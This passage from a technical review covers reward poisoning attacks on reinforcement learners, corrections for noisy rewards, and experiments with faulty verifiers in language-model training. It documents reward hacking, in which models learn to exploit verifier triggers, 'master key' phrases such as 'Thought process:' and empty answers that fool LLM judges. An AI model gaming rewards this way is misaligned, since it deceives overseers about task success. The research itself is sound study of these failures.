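Stronger attacks are possible. The evasion attack usually did more harm when the attacker penalised the actions of an expert policy instead of a random one, but this requires having an expert policy before training begins. The attacks also sometimes failed, as with one of the deep Q-learning methods on LunarLander. Xu and colleagues suggest that this learner did not find a near-optimal policy for the false rewards, which they had assumed it would.

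The 2022 attacks could lower a learner's performance but could not make it adopt a policy of the attacker's choice. Later work removed some of their limits. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) steered deep learners to various target policies on limited budgets, again without knowing the dynamics or the algorithm. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attacked learners that train on a fixed dataset and found its attack much more efficient than random ones. Attacks that succeed on popular benchmarks may not work equally well on every problem, as the robust task versions of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues illustrate.

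### Inverting a table of errors

A learner can correct for random reward flips if their rates are known. When the rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate the confusion matrix from the observed rewards and then invert it.

Suppose rewards are −1 or +1. A true −1 reads as +1 one time in ten, and a true +1 reads as −1 three times in ten. The confusion matrix has one row for each true value, with −1 first:

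C = [ 0.9  0.1 ; 0.3  0.7 ]

The learner needs a replacement x for every reading of −1 and a replacement y for every reading of +1, such that the averages come out right for both true values:

0.9x + 0.1y = −1

0.3x + 0.7y = +1

The solution is x = −4/3 and y = 2. When the true reward is +1, the average corrected reward is 0.3 × (−4/3) + 0.7 × 2 = 1, as required. The determinant of the matrix, 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.6, is Youden's index.

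To estimate the matrix, the learner groups its readings by state and action and takes the most common reading in each group as the true reward. If a pair gives +1 seven times and −1 three times, the learner counts three errors on a true reward of +1, then pools such counts over all pairs. This works only if each pair always has the same true reward and the most common reading is correct. If the warehouse robot's gauge wrongly shows 0.3 on every tight turn, the learner takes 0.3 as the true value and counts no errors.

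In CartPole, one of the test tasks, the learner earns +1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, up to 200. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. At a noise weight of 0.3 (the weight rises with the error rates), deep Q-learning averaged 173 without correction. At 0.7, it averaged 17 without correction, 186 when the rewards were corrected with the known matrix, and 189 with the estimated one. If more than half of the noisy rewards are −1, each further step lowers their expected total, so the best policy for those rewards is to let the pole fall immediately, which is consistent with the score of 17.

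Wang and colleagues also trained PPO on Atari games, usually with three runs per setting. A game screen rarely repeats exactly, so they treated neighbouring frames in a batch as one state when estimating the matrix. At a noise weight of 0.3, the estimated correction raised the average score over five games by 80.8%. The average uses raw scores, so high-scoring games dominate it. Carnival's score rose from 920 to 4,094, which accounts for about 70% of the gain, while Phoenix's barely changed and Seaquest's fell from 409 to 262.

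In some cases, training on corrected rewards led to better results than training on true ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias makes the learner explore more. With so few runs, some of these differences could also be due to chance.

### Predicting the reward from the situation

The matrix method corrects a reading of +1 in the same way wherever it occurs. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) train a second network, the reward critic, that also uses the state, the action and the next state. The critic divides the reward range into intervals and predicts how the readings for each situation are distributed over them. The method treats the most probable interval as the true one and moves the reading into it. Because the network generalises between similar situations,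 the learner does not need to see the same state many times.

The basic version must be given the reward range and the number of intervals in the error process, while the general version estimates both during training. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and selects among them by how prediction loss changes as the number of intervals grows. It sets the range from the reward readings of the latest 20 epochs, because older readings come from a worse policy and can hide an improvement. Keeping all the old readings lowered the average score on HalfCheetah from 2,698 to 1,668, even with correct rewards.

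The main experiments trained PPO on four MuJoCo tasks (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Reacher), with 50 seeds per setting. The reward range was divided into 6, 10 or 16 intervals, and the errors moved between 10% and 70% of rewards out of their true interval, for 48 settings in all. The general version came within 5% of the best score in 44 settings, compared with 12 for the best competing method that also needed no prior information. Even with the true confusion matrix, the method of Wang and colleagues did worse than plain PPO on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The reward critic has therefore superseded the 2020 correction for continuous rewards with errors of this kind.

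Chen and colleagues no longer assume a finite list of reward values or a supplied matrix. They still assume that the error is random and depends only on the true reward, not on the situation or the learner's behavior. The true interval must also be the most common reading. With ten intervals and 70% of readings false, the true interval keeps 30%, and each false one gets less than 8% if the errors are evenly spread. With two intervals, the same error rate would make the false one more common. Because of these assumptions, the method also fails with the robot's faulty gauge.

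Simpler noise, tested with 20 seeds, often did little harm to plain PPO. In one test, the noise replaced 10% to 40% of the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1. These numbers average zero, so the expected observed reward is the true reward scaled down. Under this noise, PPO scored 2,779 on HalfCheetah and the general version of the critic scored 2,332. On Hopper, PPO scored higher with Gaussian noise (2,699) than with correct rewards (2,123), which Chen and colleagues attribute to extra exploration.

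The results on Reacher changed when the random rewards came from the task's full reward range. PPO's score fell from −4.9 with correct rewards to −31.4, or to −8.4 with the critic, even though this noise leaves the best policy unchanged because Reacher's episodes all have the same length.

### Recent tests with SAC, PPO and trained attackers

Zhang and colleagues left open whether other learners, such as PPO and SAC, could gain the same protection as their filtered TRPO. Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, apply a simpler defence to SAC. Their learner controls a transmitter and a signal-redirecting panel in a simulated radio network. It tries to maximise the data rate of unlicensed users without disturbing licensed ones. The defence clips rewards and filters out statistical outliers, and they report that it maintained the users' performance under attack.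 Such a defence suits rewards that are far too large, but it would probably miss a small, consistent bias because the biased rewards would look normal.

Most of these experiments use hand-designed attacks, but *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains the attacker along with the learner. The two take turns improving against each other on 200 tasks in parallel, and the attacker is penalized for exceeding its budget. The baselines are NPG, PPO and Q-learning, and a weaker random attack adds one fixed offset to the reward for each action. Training can find weaknesses that a designer would overlook, but it may also produce a poor attack, so withstanding the trained attacker does not guarantee robustness to other attacks.

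### How the results compare with the bounds

The experiments match several predictions. Altering rewards in ways that had the same expected effect on every action mostly did little harm, but the same amount of alteration aimed at chosen actions could destroy a policy. Small false rewards in a few episodes barely affected TRPO, while very large ones made a filter necessary.

The numerical guarantees are much too conservative for the flipping attack. With γ = 0.99 and four actions, the tabular NPG bound is informative only if fewer than one episode in 4 million is corrupt, yet TRPO on Humanoid withstood flipped rewards in one episode in a hundred. A cleverer attack that corrupts the same fraction of episodes might do far more damage, so this comparison does not show how much the bound could be tightened.

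The evasion attack suggests some caution, since it ruined SAC and TD3 by altering 1% or 2% of steps. The corrupted fraction ε counts episodes, not steps. Over 600,000 training steps, 2% is 12,000 steps, and the attack could alter at most 100 steps per episode. A full attack therefore had to alter steps in at least 120 episodes, and may have done so in most of them. Zhang and colleagues tested their filter only on rewards that were flipped and multiplied, so we don't know how well it handles penalties spread thinly over many episodes.

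In other cases the ceilings for exact optimisation underestimate the loss in real training. According to them, PPO should lose nothing on Reacher, where the noise leaves the best policy unchanged, and TRPO should lose nothing at a multiplier of 64 if the attacker picks episodes at random. Both failed because they had to estimate gradients from limited and very noisy data. The size of individual errors can therefore matter even when their average effect is harmless.

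## Experiments with deliberately faulty rewards in language-model training

A language model training on maths or programming problems usually receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Any mistake by the verifier is then an error of 1, the full range of the reward, so the uniform bound guarantees nothing. Several research groups have falsified such rewards on purpose, and the resulting loss in performance ranged from almost none to complete collapse.

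### How GRPO turns marks into updates

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that treats each question as a one-step problem and the whole answer as the action. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, often eight, and the verifier gives each a reward r. The training program then computes an advantage for each answer,

A = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

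and moves the parameters along the average of A · ∇log π(answer | question). Answers that score above the group's average become more likely and the rest become less likely. The group mean does the job of the value network that PPO has to train.

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong answers, each of the three accepted answers has an advantage of 1.29, and the update reinforces the wrong one as strongly as the right ones. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update.

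### Why random errors keep right answers ahead

Let r* be the true reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), FP the false-positive rate and FN the false-negative rate. If these rates are the same for all answers, a wrong answer earns FP on average and a right one earns 1 − FN. Both cases fit one formula:

E[observed reward] = FP + J · r*, where J = 1 − FP − FN

Youden's index, J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (FP). As long as J is positive, correct answers receive a higher reward on average than incorrect ones. Subtracting the group mean removes FP, which adds the same constant to the expected reward of every answer.

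A verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones has J = 0.5. If the model is right half the time, a quarter of the verifier's marks are wrong. But a right answer still earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so a learner that fully optimised these marks would still reach the optimal policy.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how fast GRPO learns from such marks. Let p be the chance that the model answers a given question wrongly, and let one parameter z control it through p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The score with respect to z is 1 − p for a wrong answer and −p for a right one, so the average update to z is p(1−p) times the difference between the average advantages of wrong and right answers. That difference is −J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the observed rewards. A small change in z changes p by p(1−p) times as much, which brings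 in the same factor again:

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1−p)²

Here η is the learning rate, σ² = q(1−q), and q = 1 − FN − Jp is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move. If J is negative, p rises towards 1, and more training makes the model worse. The equation also gives no movement at p = 1, because the model then writes no right answers for the verifier to reward. Rad and colleagues extend the analysis to questions with several kinds of right and wrong answer, where the sign of J still determines whether p rises or falls.

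They describe the effect of noise as "rate, not fate", since any positive J leads to the same end point, and they say that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. Their equation supports this when half the answers are right (p = 0.5), where J/σ is about 1 for the verifier above and 2 for a perfect one. But the slowdown grows as the model improves. According to the equation, the model needs about 2.4 times as long as with a perfect verifier to go from 50% right to 90%, and about five times as long to reach 99%. When nearly all answers are right, a perfect verifier gives nearly identical marks, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the effect of the few remaining mistakes. False negatives keep the standard deviation large, which removes this boost.

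### A test on programming problems

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. They treated unit-test results as the truth and flipped them at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. The table gives the share of 594 unseen problems that the model solved at the first attempt, which was 12.8% before training.

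| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction where the equation predicts. A verifier that accepts 70% of wrong programs still improves the model a little. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually catch up with the clean one.

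The equation predicts the speed of change less accurately at J = −0.1. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, it predicts movement about fifteen times slower than with perfect marks. In the experiment, however, the model lost 12.6 points, whereas it gained only 8 with perfect marks. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model gets worse, it may write longer answers, which the software cuts off and marks as wrong, pushing J down further.

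At J = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but by those formulas the verifier with only false positives should have done better. The early phase of training explains the result better. On a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, a verifier that wrongly rejects 70% of right programs accepts 4% of all programs, so σ is 0.19. A verifier that wrongly accepts 70% of wrong programs accepts 74% of all programs, so σ is 0.44. J is the same for both, so the equation gives learning 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives. The order reverses on problems that the model usually solves, so false positives should do more harm on hard problems and false negatives on easy ones.

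### How much random error models tolerate

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems with PPO and no KL penalty. For a randomly chosen share of the questions, they flipped the reward for every answer the model gave. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and still reached 72.02% with 40% of the questions flipped. Training failed when 50% were flipped.

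This agrees with the J analysis, in which flipping 40% of questions gives J = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. In GRPO, flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it, so 60% of the questions push the model the right way and 40% push it the wrong way, leaving a fifth of the normal push. That is enough for the model to learn if the skills it needs are common to many questions. Lv and colleagues plot the first 150 updates, with batches of 128 drawn from 57,000 problems, so the model had little chance to memorise a false reward for any one problem.

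Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Lv and colleagues describe its tolerance of noise as poor, and Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that it collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped. At that rate J is 0.4, which according to the equation should only slow learning. But the equation tracks only the average update, and in a weak model the scatter around that average may outweigh it. A low starting score cannot be the whole reason, because Qwen also started at 5%. Lv and colleagues think Qwen had already learned to reason before this training, so even noisy rewards could bring that ability out.

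Researchers disagree about whether flipping individual answers does more harm than flipping whole questions. Lv and colleagues argue individual flips hardly matter because they only make correct rewards sparser. But Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tried both on programming tasks, and Gupta and Joshi report the opposite result. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

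GRPO's normalisation is a likely explanation. Suppose all eight answers to a question are right. Flipping the whole group gives eight zeros, and the question has no effect. Flipping one answer gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven 0.38 each, so a question that should have had no effect now strongly penalises a right answer. With 10% individual flips, more than half of such groups contain at least one flipped answer. These errors cancel on average because the flips are random, but they make each update noisier. Lv and colleagues used PPO, which does not divide by the spread of rewards within each question's group, and this may be why they expected individual flips to be harmless.

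### Penalties, clipping and short runs

*Noise-corrected GRPO*, by El Mansouri and co-authors, also flipped the rewards for individual answers, mainly on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. According to Gupta and Joshi, the flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates. J was positive, so on the "rate, not fate" view the models should only have needed more training time. Three features of the training probably explain part of the loss.

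Each run lasted a fixed number of passes through the data, so a model that learned at half speed would end with a lower score, regardless of what score it might have reached with more training.

Another is a KL penalty towards the starting policy. Adding it to the equation of Rad and colleagues creates a balance point where the penalty's pull equals the push from the rewards. Suppose the model starts with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and the penalty's coefficient is one twentieth of η. With error-free rewards, the balance point is about 97% right. With the verifier that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, it is about 89%, and further training does not close the gap. When J is negative, the penalty prevents complete failure, because the balance point is above 0%.

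The third is clipping, which the runs did not use. PPO and standard GRPO stop pushing a probability further once it has risen or fallen by more than a set factor, such as 20%. Rad and colleagues show that clipping does not change the average update when steps are small. When steps are large, it limits how far a few faulty rewards can move the model in one update. In a short test by El Mansouri and colleagues, restoring clipping raised the noisy run's score by about 6 points.

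### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The formula for J does not cover a verifier that accepts any answer containing a certain word. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call such errors systematic and plant them in verifiers to see how a model would respond.

Gupta and Joshi used automatically generated arithmetic problems. They report that the model reached 85.6% accuracy with a correct verifier, but fell to 0.6% when the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python". When the verifier instead accepted any answer opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that was rewarded only half the time.

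Egashira and colleagues found, as Gupta and Joshi report, that the fall in accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage multiplied by how often the trigger appears before training. The conditional advantage is roughly how much higher answers with the trigger score than the model's answers in general.

Suppose answers containing the trigger are always wrong, and the model gets 60% of its other answers right. If the verifier accepts every answer with the trigger, those answers receive a reward of 1, compared with an average of 0.6 for the others. This advantage of 0.4 makes the trigger more common during training. If the verifier accepts only half of the answers with the trigger, their advantage is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and training makes the trigger rarer. But for a model that gets only 30% of its other answers right, the same acceptance rate gives the trigger an advantage of 0.2, so training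 makes it more common. The same verifier error can therefore ruin a weak model even if it is harmless to a more accurate one.

The initial frequency matters because the model has to write the trigger before the verifier can reward it. If one answer in 100 contains the trigger, about 8% of groups of eight include it. If one in 10,000 does, fewer than one group in 1,000 includes it, and the model may have learned to solve the problems before it has produced many answers with the trigger. Once the trigger starts to spread, each update makes it more common in the next batch, so its growth speeds up.

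Measuring J before training does not reveal this problem. If one wrong answer in 1,000 contains a trigger that the verifier always accepts, and the verifier is otherwise perfect, J is 0.999. Once every answer contains the trigger, the verifier accepts everything and J is 0. J depends on the answers as well as the verifier, and training changes the answers. In the Python experiment, by comparison, the model still improved with a verifier that accepted 70% of wrong programs at random.

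Models also learn to avoid systematic false negatives. When a checker rejected answers in English, the model switched to Chinese. Accuracy levelled off early when the false rejections covered a whole type of problem, presumably because rewording could not earn a reward on those problems.

Egashira and colleagues tried to prevent these failures by alternating the faulty verifier with a correct one. With the correct verifier at every tenth update, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required the correct verifier at every second update, and even then the model kept writing the trigger, because doing so reduced its reward too little for the habit to disappear.

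Rewarding a model for using certain phrases can improve its accuracy for a while, even if its answers are never checked. Lv and colleagues collected 40 phrases common in good solutions, such as "First I need to", and gave Qwen-2.5-7B a reward of 0.025 each time one appeared, up to a total of 1, with a penalty for repetition. The model reached 70.21% on MATH-500, within 6 points of the model they trained on correct rewards. Its accuracy then declined because it kept revisiting its reasoning from new angles, which earned more reward without counting as repetition, until it reached the length limit before giving an answer.

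### Answer keys that contain the model's own mistakes

The answer key can also contain errors. If the key lists a random wrong number, the model will rarely write that number, so all its answers will usually get a reward of 0 and the question will have no effect on training. But if the key lists a mistake that the model tends to make, the verifier will reward that mistake.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and makes one particular mistake 20% of the time. If the answer key lists that mistake as correct, the verifier rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J for this question is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

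In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a model's wrong answers as training labels. Gupta and Joshi report that average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhu and Kang found that rewarding only the format of an answer consistently gave better results than using the wrong labels. The model also wrote shorter answers.

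Zhu and Kang measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. On MATH-500, the model trained entirely on wrong labels did about as well as the untrained model at k = 1 but worse at larger k. On two harder tests, it did worse at nearly every k. Training had made some right answers too rare to appear even in several attempts.

It is surprising that the loss was not larger, since J was presumably negative on most questions when every label was wrong, and an average J of −0.1 was enough to destroy the model in the Python experiment. One possible reason is that mistakes on different maths questions have little in common, so learning a wrong answer to one question teaches the model little about the next. Under random flips with a negative J, any habit that makes programs fail earns more reward on every problem, so the model can learn to fail in general. Using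 the word "python" was also a habit that worked on every problem.

Zhu and Kang's work also raises doubts about experiments that count every label built to be wrong as an error. When they checked their own labels of this kind, 16.4% were right, because the original key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. A training set intended to be all noise may therefore contain a useful amount of signal.

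### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, a designer can try to undo the errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward r by

(r − FP) / J

as Wang and colleagues did for control tasks. In GRPO, however, this has no effect if the designer applies it before the group normalisation, because it stretches the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor, 1/J. Cai and colleagues therefore feed the corrected value straight into the update as the weight of each answer.

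The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It gives an accepted answer a weight of FN and a rejected one a weight of FN − 1. With FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.2, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −J, where J = 1 − FP − FN. The average update therefore pushes only against wrong answers and points in the same direction as the true gradient. The weights never exceed 1 in size, whereas the backward correction divides by J and becomes very noisy when J is small.

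Both corrections assume that the error rates are the same for every question and answer, that errors are independent of everything else about the answer, and that J is positive. Under these assumptions, the uncorrected rewards already push the policy in the right direction on average. The forward weight is the observed reward minus 0.8, and subtracting a constant from every weight does not change the average update, because the score vectors average to zero. So I doubt the corrections work by removing a bias in direction. The backward correction restores the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty, and both corrections avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation, which may matter more.

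Cai and colleagues tested the corrections on four small models. With random errors at these rates, both corrections brought the Qwen and Llama models' average scores on six maths tests close to those from training on true rewards. Wrong estimates of the error rates hardly affected the forward correction, but overestimates made the backward one perform worse.

In a harder test, the false-negative rate was 5% for answers in standard formats and 45% for those in unusual ones, such as decimals, while the false-positive rate was 20% throughout. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction, and 31.9% with the forward correction. The fall without correction is hard to reconcile with the J analysis, because even right answers in unusual formats earned an average reward of 0.55, compared with 0.2 for wrong answers.

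A checker's error rates are unknown in practice, so Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a second, more lenient verifier. When the errors were a rule-based checker's own, combining this estimate with the forward correction raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker.

Neither correction suits errors tied to particular answers. The forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels even with the true error rates, and Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a model could exploit. Neither is likely to work against such errors because both give all accepted answers the same weight, so a wrong answer containing "python" gets as much credit as a right one.

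### Gains from purely random rewards

The equation predicts no progress at J = 0. Shao and co-authors reported an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards*. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. As Gupta and Joshi describe it, Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

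Shao and co-authors attribute the gain to clipping. If the clip applies once a probability has changed by 20% in either direction, a phrase with a probability of 0.9 is affected only by the lower limit, because its probability cannot rise by 20%. Random rewards would otherwise push the probability up and down equally, so limiting only the falls leaves a net push upwards. Clipping can therefore strengthen whatever a model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, and on this account random rewards raised its score by making it do so more often.

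*Reasoning or Memorization?*, by Wu and co-authors, offers a different explanation: the model's training data had included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. If a model has memorized the answers, almost any training that makes it favor its most probable output could raise the score without teaching it anything.

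*Exploration vs. Exploitation*, by a third group, disputes the clipping account. The group calculates that the push from clipping is too small to act as a signal. They also report that random rewards improved models outside the Qwen family too, and they attribute these gains to the strength of the model. The three studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Contamination seems to me the best-supported explanation for the large gain on MATH-500, because it also accounts for the weak result on the newer test. It does not explain gains in other families unless those models had also seen the tests.

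The dispute affects how far the other experiments can be trusted. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Rad and colleagues ran a control at J = 0 that gained only 0.6 points, so their 8-point gain from correct marks must come almost entirely from the marks. Lv and colleagues' run with 50% flips is also a control of this kind, and it failed to learn. The synthetic-noise comparison by Cai and colleagues has no such control, although it includes Qwen2.5-Math models and MATH-500. Part of its improvement over the untrained model could have come from training of any kind, so the differences between corrected and uncorrected runs are better evidence than the total gains.

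## Reward errors that arose unplanned in language-model training

Verifiers also make errors that nobody introduced on purpose. Many of these errors depend on how an answer is written, so a model can learn to exploit them. Several groups trained models against a verifier they trusted and found out only afterwards which answers it rewarded.

### Which mistakes working verifiers make

Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2026), one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi survey, found that at least 99% of the maths answers these checkers accepted were right, but that the checkers rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general-science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers. *TinyV* (2026) examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. These had been rejected most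 often because their language, format or notation differed from the key's.

The settings matter as well as the software. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) gave four configurations of widely used maths checkers the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of them and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on half of the answers. The audit also found a false positive that occurs every time: one checker accepts an answer that is off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or more. (A relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect.)

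Test suites usually err the other way, accepting wrong programs because they omit the inputs on which those programs fail. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, accept 15.3% of the base-model programs that longer test suites reject, although only about half of these programs were wrong on inspection. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are repairs to real software. For 28.5% of a sample of these tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

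A language model can also act as the judge, reading the question, the answer and the reference answer and replying yes or no. Such judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, Cai and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% for a model-based verifier, compared with 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based checker. Youden's index is therefore about 0.50 for the model-based verifier and 0.90 for the rule-based checker. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM is one exception. In one test it accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of right ones.

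These averages don't show the errors that matter most in training. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on ten responses that contain no solution, such as a colon, a blank space, "Solution" and "Thought process:", which they call master keys. The table shows how often each judge accepted master keys over five sets of questions, alongside the judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a collection of ordinary answers that people have checked.

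| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Master keys accepted, average | Master keys accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |

The judges differ by only about three points in accuracy but by a factor of 13 in how often they accept an empty phrase. An accuracy test doesn't measure this weakness because ordinary test answers rarely consist of only a colon. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may do better.

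Giving the judge the question seems to be part of the cause. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the answer and the key, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of master keys fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Perhaps a judge given the question solves it and then compares its own solution with the key. On open-ended questions, acceptance fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking the majority of five verdicts raised acceptance on GSM8K to 95.5%.

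### Training runs in which the model found the error

Zhao and colleagues discovered master keys through a failed training run in which Qwen2.5-72B was the judge. The model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply, and it ended up writing little more than openers such as "Solution". Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of its outputs became "Thought Process:".

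The opener "Thought process:" was both well rewarded and easy to find, like the planted triggers that spread. Qwen2.5-72B accepted it 67% of the time on questions from a mixture of subjects, and many genuine solutions begin that way.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, saw the same kind of failure under better-controlled conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, using the larger Qwen3-30B as the judge. They gave the model no hints about what might fool the judge. They ran the experiment ten times, with 8,000 answers per run. Five of the ten runs collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. The model had learned to write nothing, and 88% of the wrong answers that the judge accepted across both sets of problems were empty.

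A run counts as collapsed here if at least 200 of the 8,000 answers (2.5%) are false positives, which is a low threshold. On GSM8K, two of the three collapsed runs had 275 and 236 false positives, and about 80% of the answers the judge accepted in those runs were still correct. The third had 5,629, which is 85% of all the false positives in the ten runs. With the same judge and training recipe, the damage ranged from a small number of false positives to thousands, depending on which answers the model happened to produce during training.

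A larger model exploited the judge less. In three runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues counted 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse. That model could solve more of the problems, so giving empty answers would have raised its reward by less.

Advance tests of a judge were a poor predictor of what happened in training. Li and colleagues collected short strings that general-purpose judges wrongly accept as correct answers and tried them on four specialised judges. Omni-Judge accepted at least one string on 99% of MATH problems, while general-verifier accepted none on any problem. Yet all five training runs with general-verifier collapsed, with about half of all outputs counted as false positives. If an answer broke off before reaching a result, general-verifier filled in the missing result and marked the answer correct. Omni-Judge caused no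 collapse, because the small model being trained never wrote the strings that Omni-Judge wrongly accepts. Results from advance tests also conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that general-verifier accepted a blank space, one of a set of strings known as master keys, on 66.8% of MATH problems, but Li and colleagues recorded 0% for the same set, presumably because they ran the verifier differently.

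A verifier can also reward the wrong behaviour even when every check it makes is correct. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff and co-authors studied puzzles in which a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. The verifier is a deterministic program that tests whether the response labels each example correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that trained models stopped looking for rules and listed the labels instead, one of them on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. In one training run, the measured and true rewards began to diverge after about 250 steps, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale.

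### Leaky tests that did little harm

False positives in the reward do not always become more common during training. C. Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared models trained on MBPP with its original, incomplete tests to models trained with better tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the leaky tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on unseen problems by only 0.20. The false positives did not become more common over 800 steps.

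A likely reason is that each gap in the tests, like a mistake in an answer key, affects only one problem, whereas an empty answer or a stock opener worked on a large share of problems.

False negatives do milder harm. *TinyV* corrected a rule-based checker's rejections of correct answers during training, which raised the model's final score from 51.82 to 54.46. In one study, models avoided rejection by putting their answers in the box that a popular maths checker looks for, which is harmless and probably what the checker's designers wanted.

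### Error rates that change as the model changes

Training can shift a verifier's error rates, which is easiest to see when a model supplies its own answer key. In *TTRL* (2025), a model answers each question many times, and the most common answer serves as the key. At the start of training, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose three of eight answers agree on a wrong result and the other five are wrong in five different ways. The key is wrong, but those five answers still correctly receive a reward of 0. Training then makes the shared wrong answer more common. Once all eight answers agree on it, every reward is wrong, although the rule for assigning rewards has not changed.

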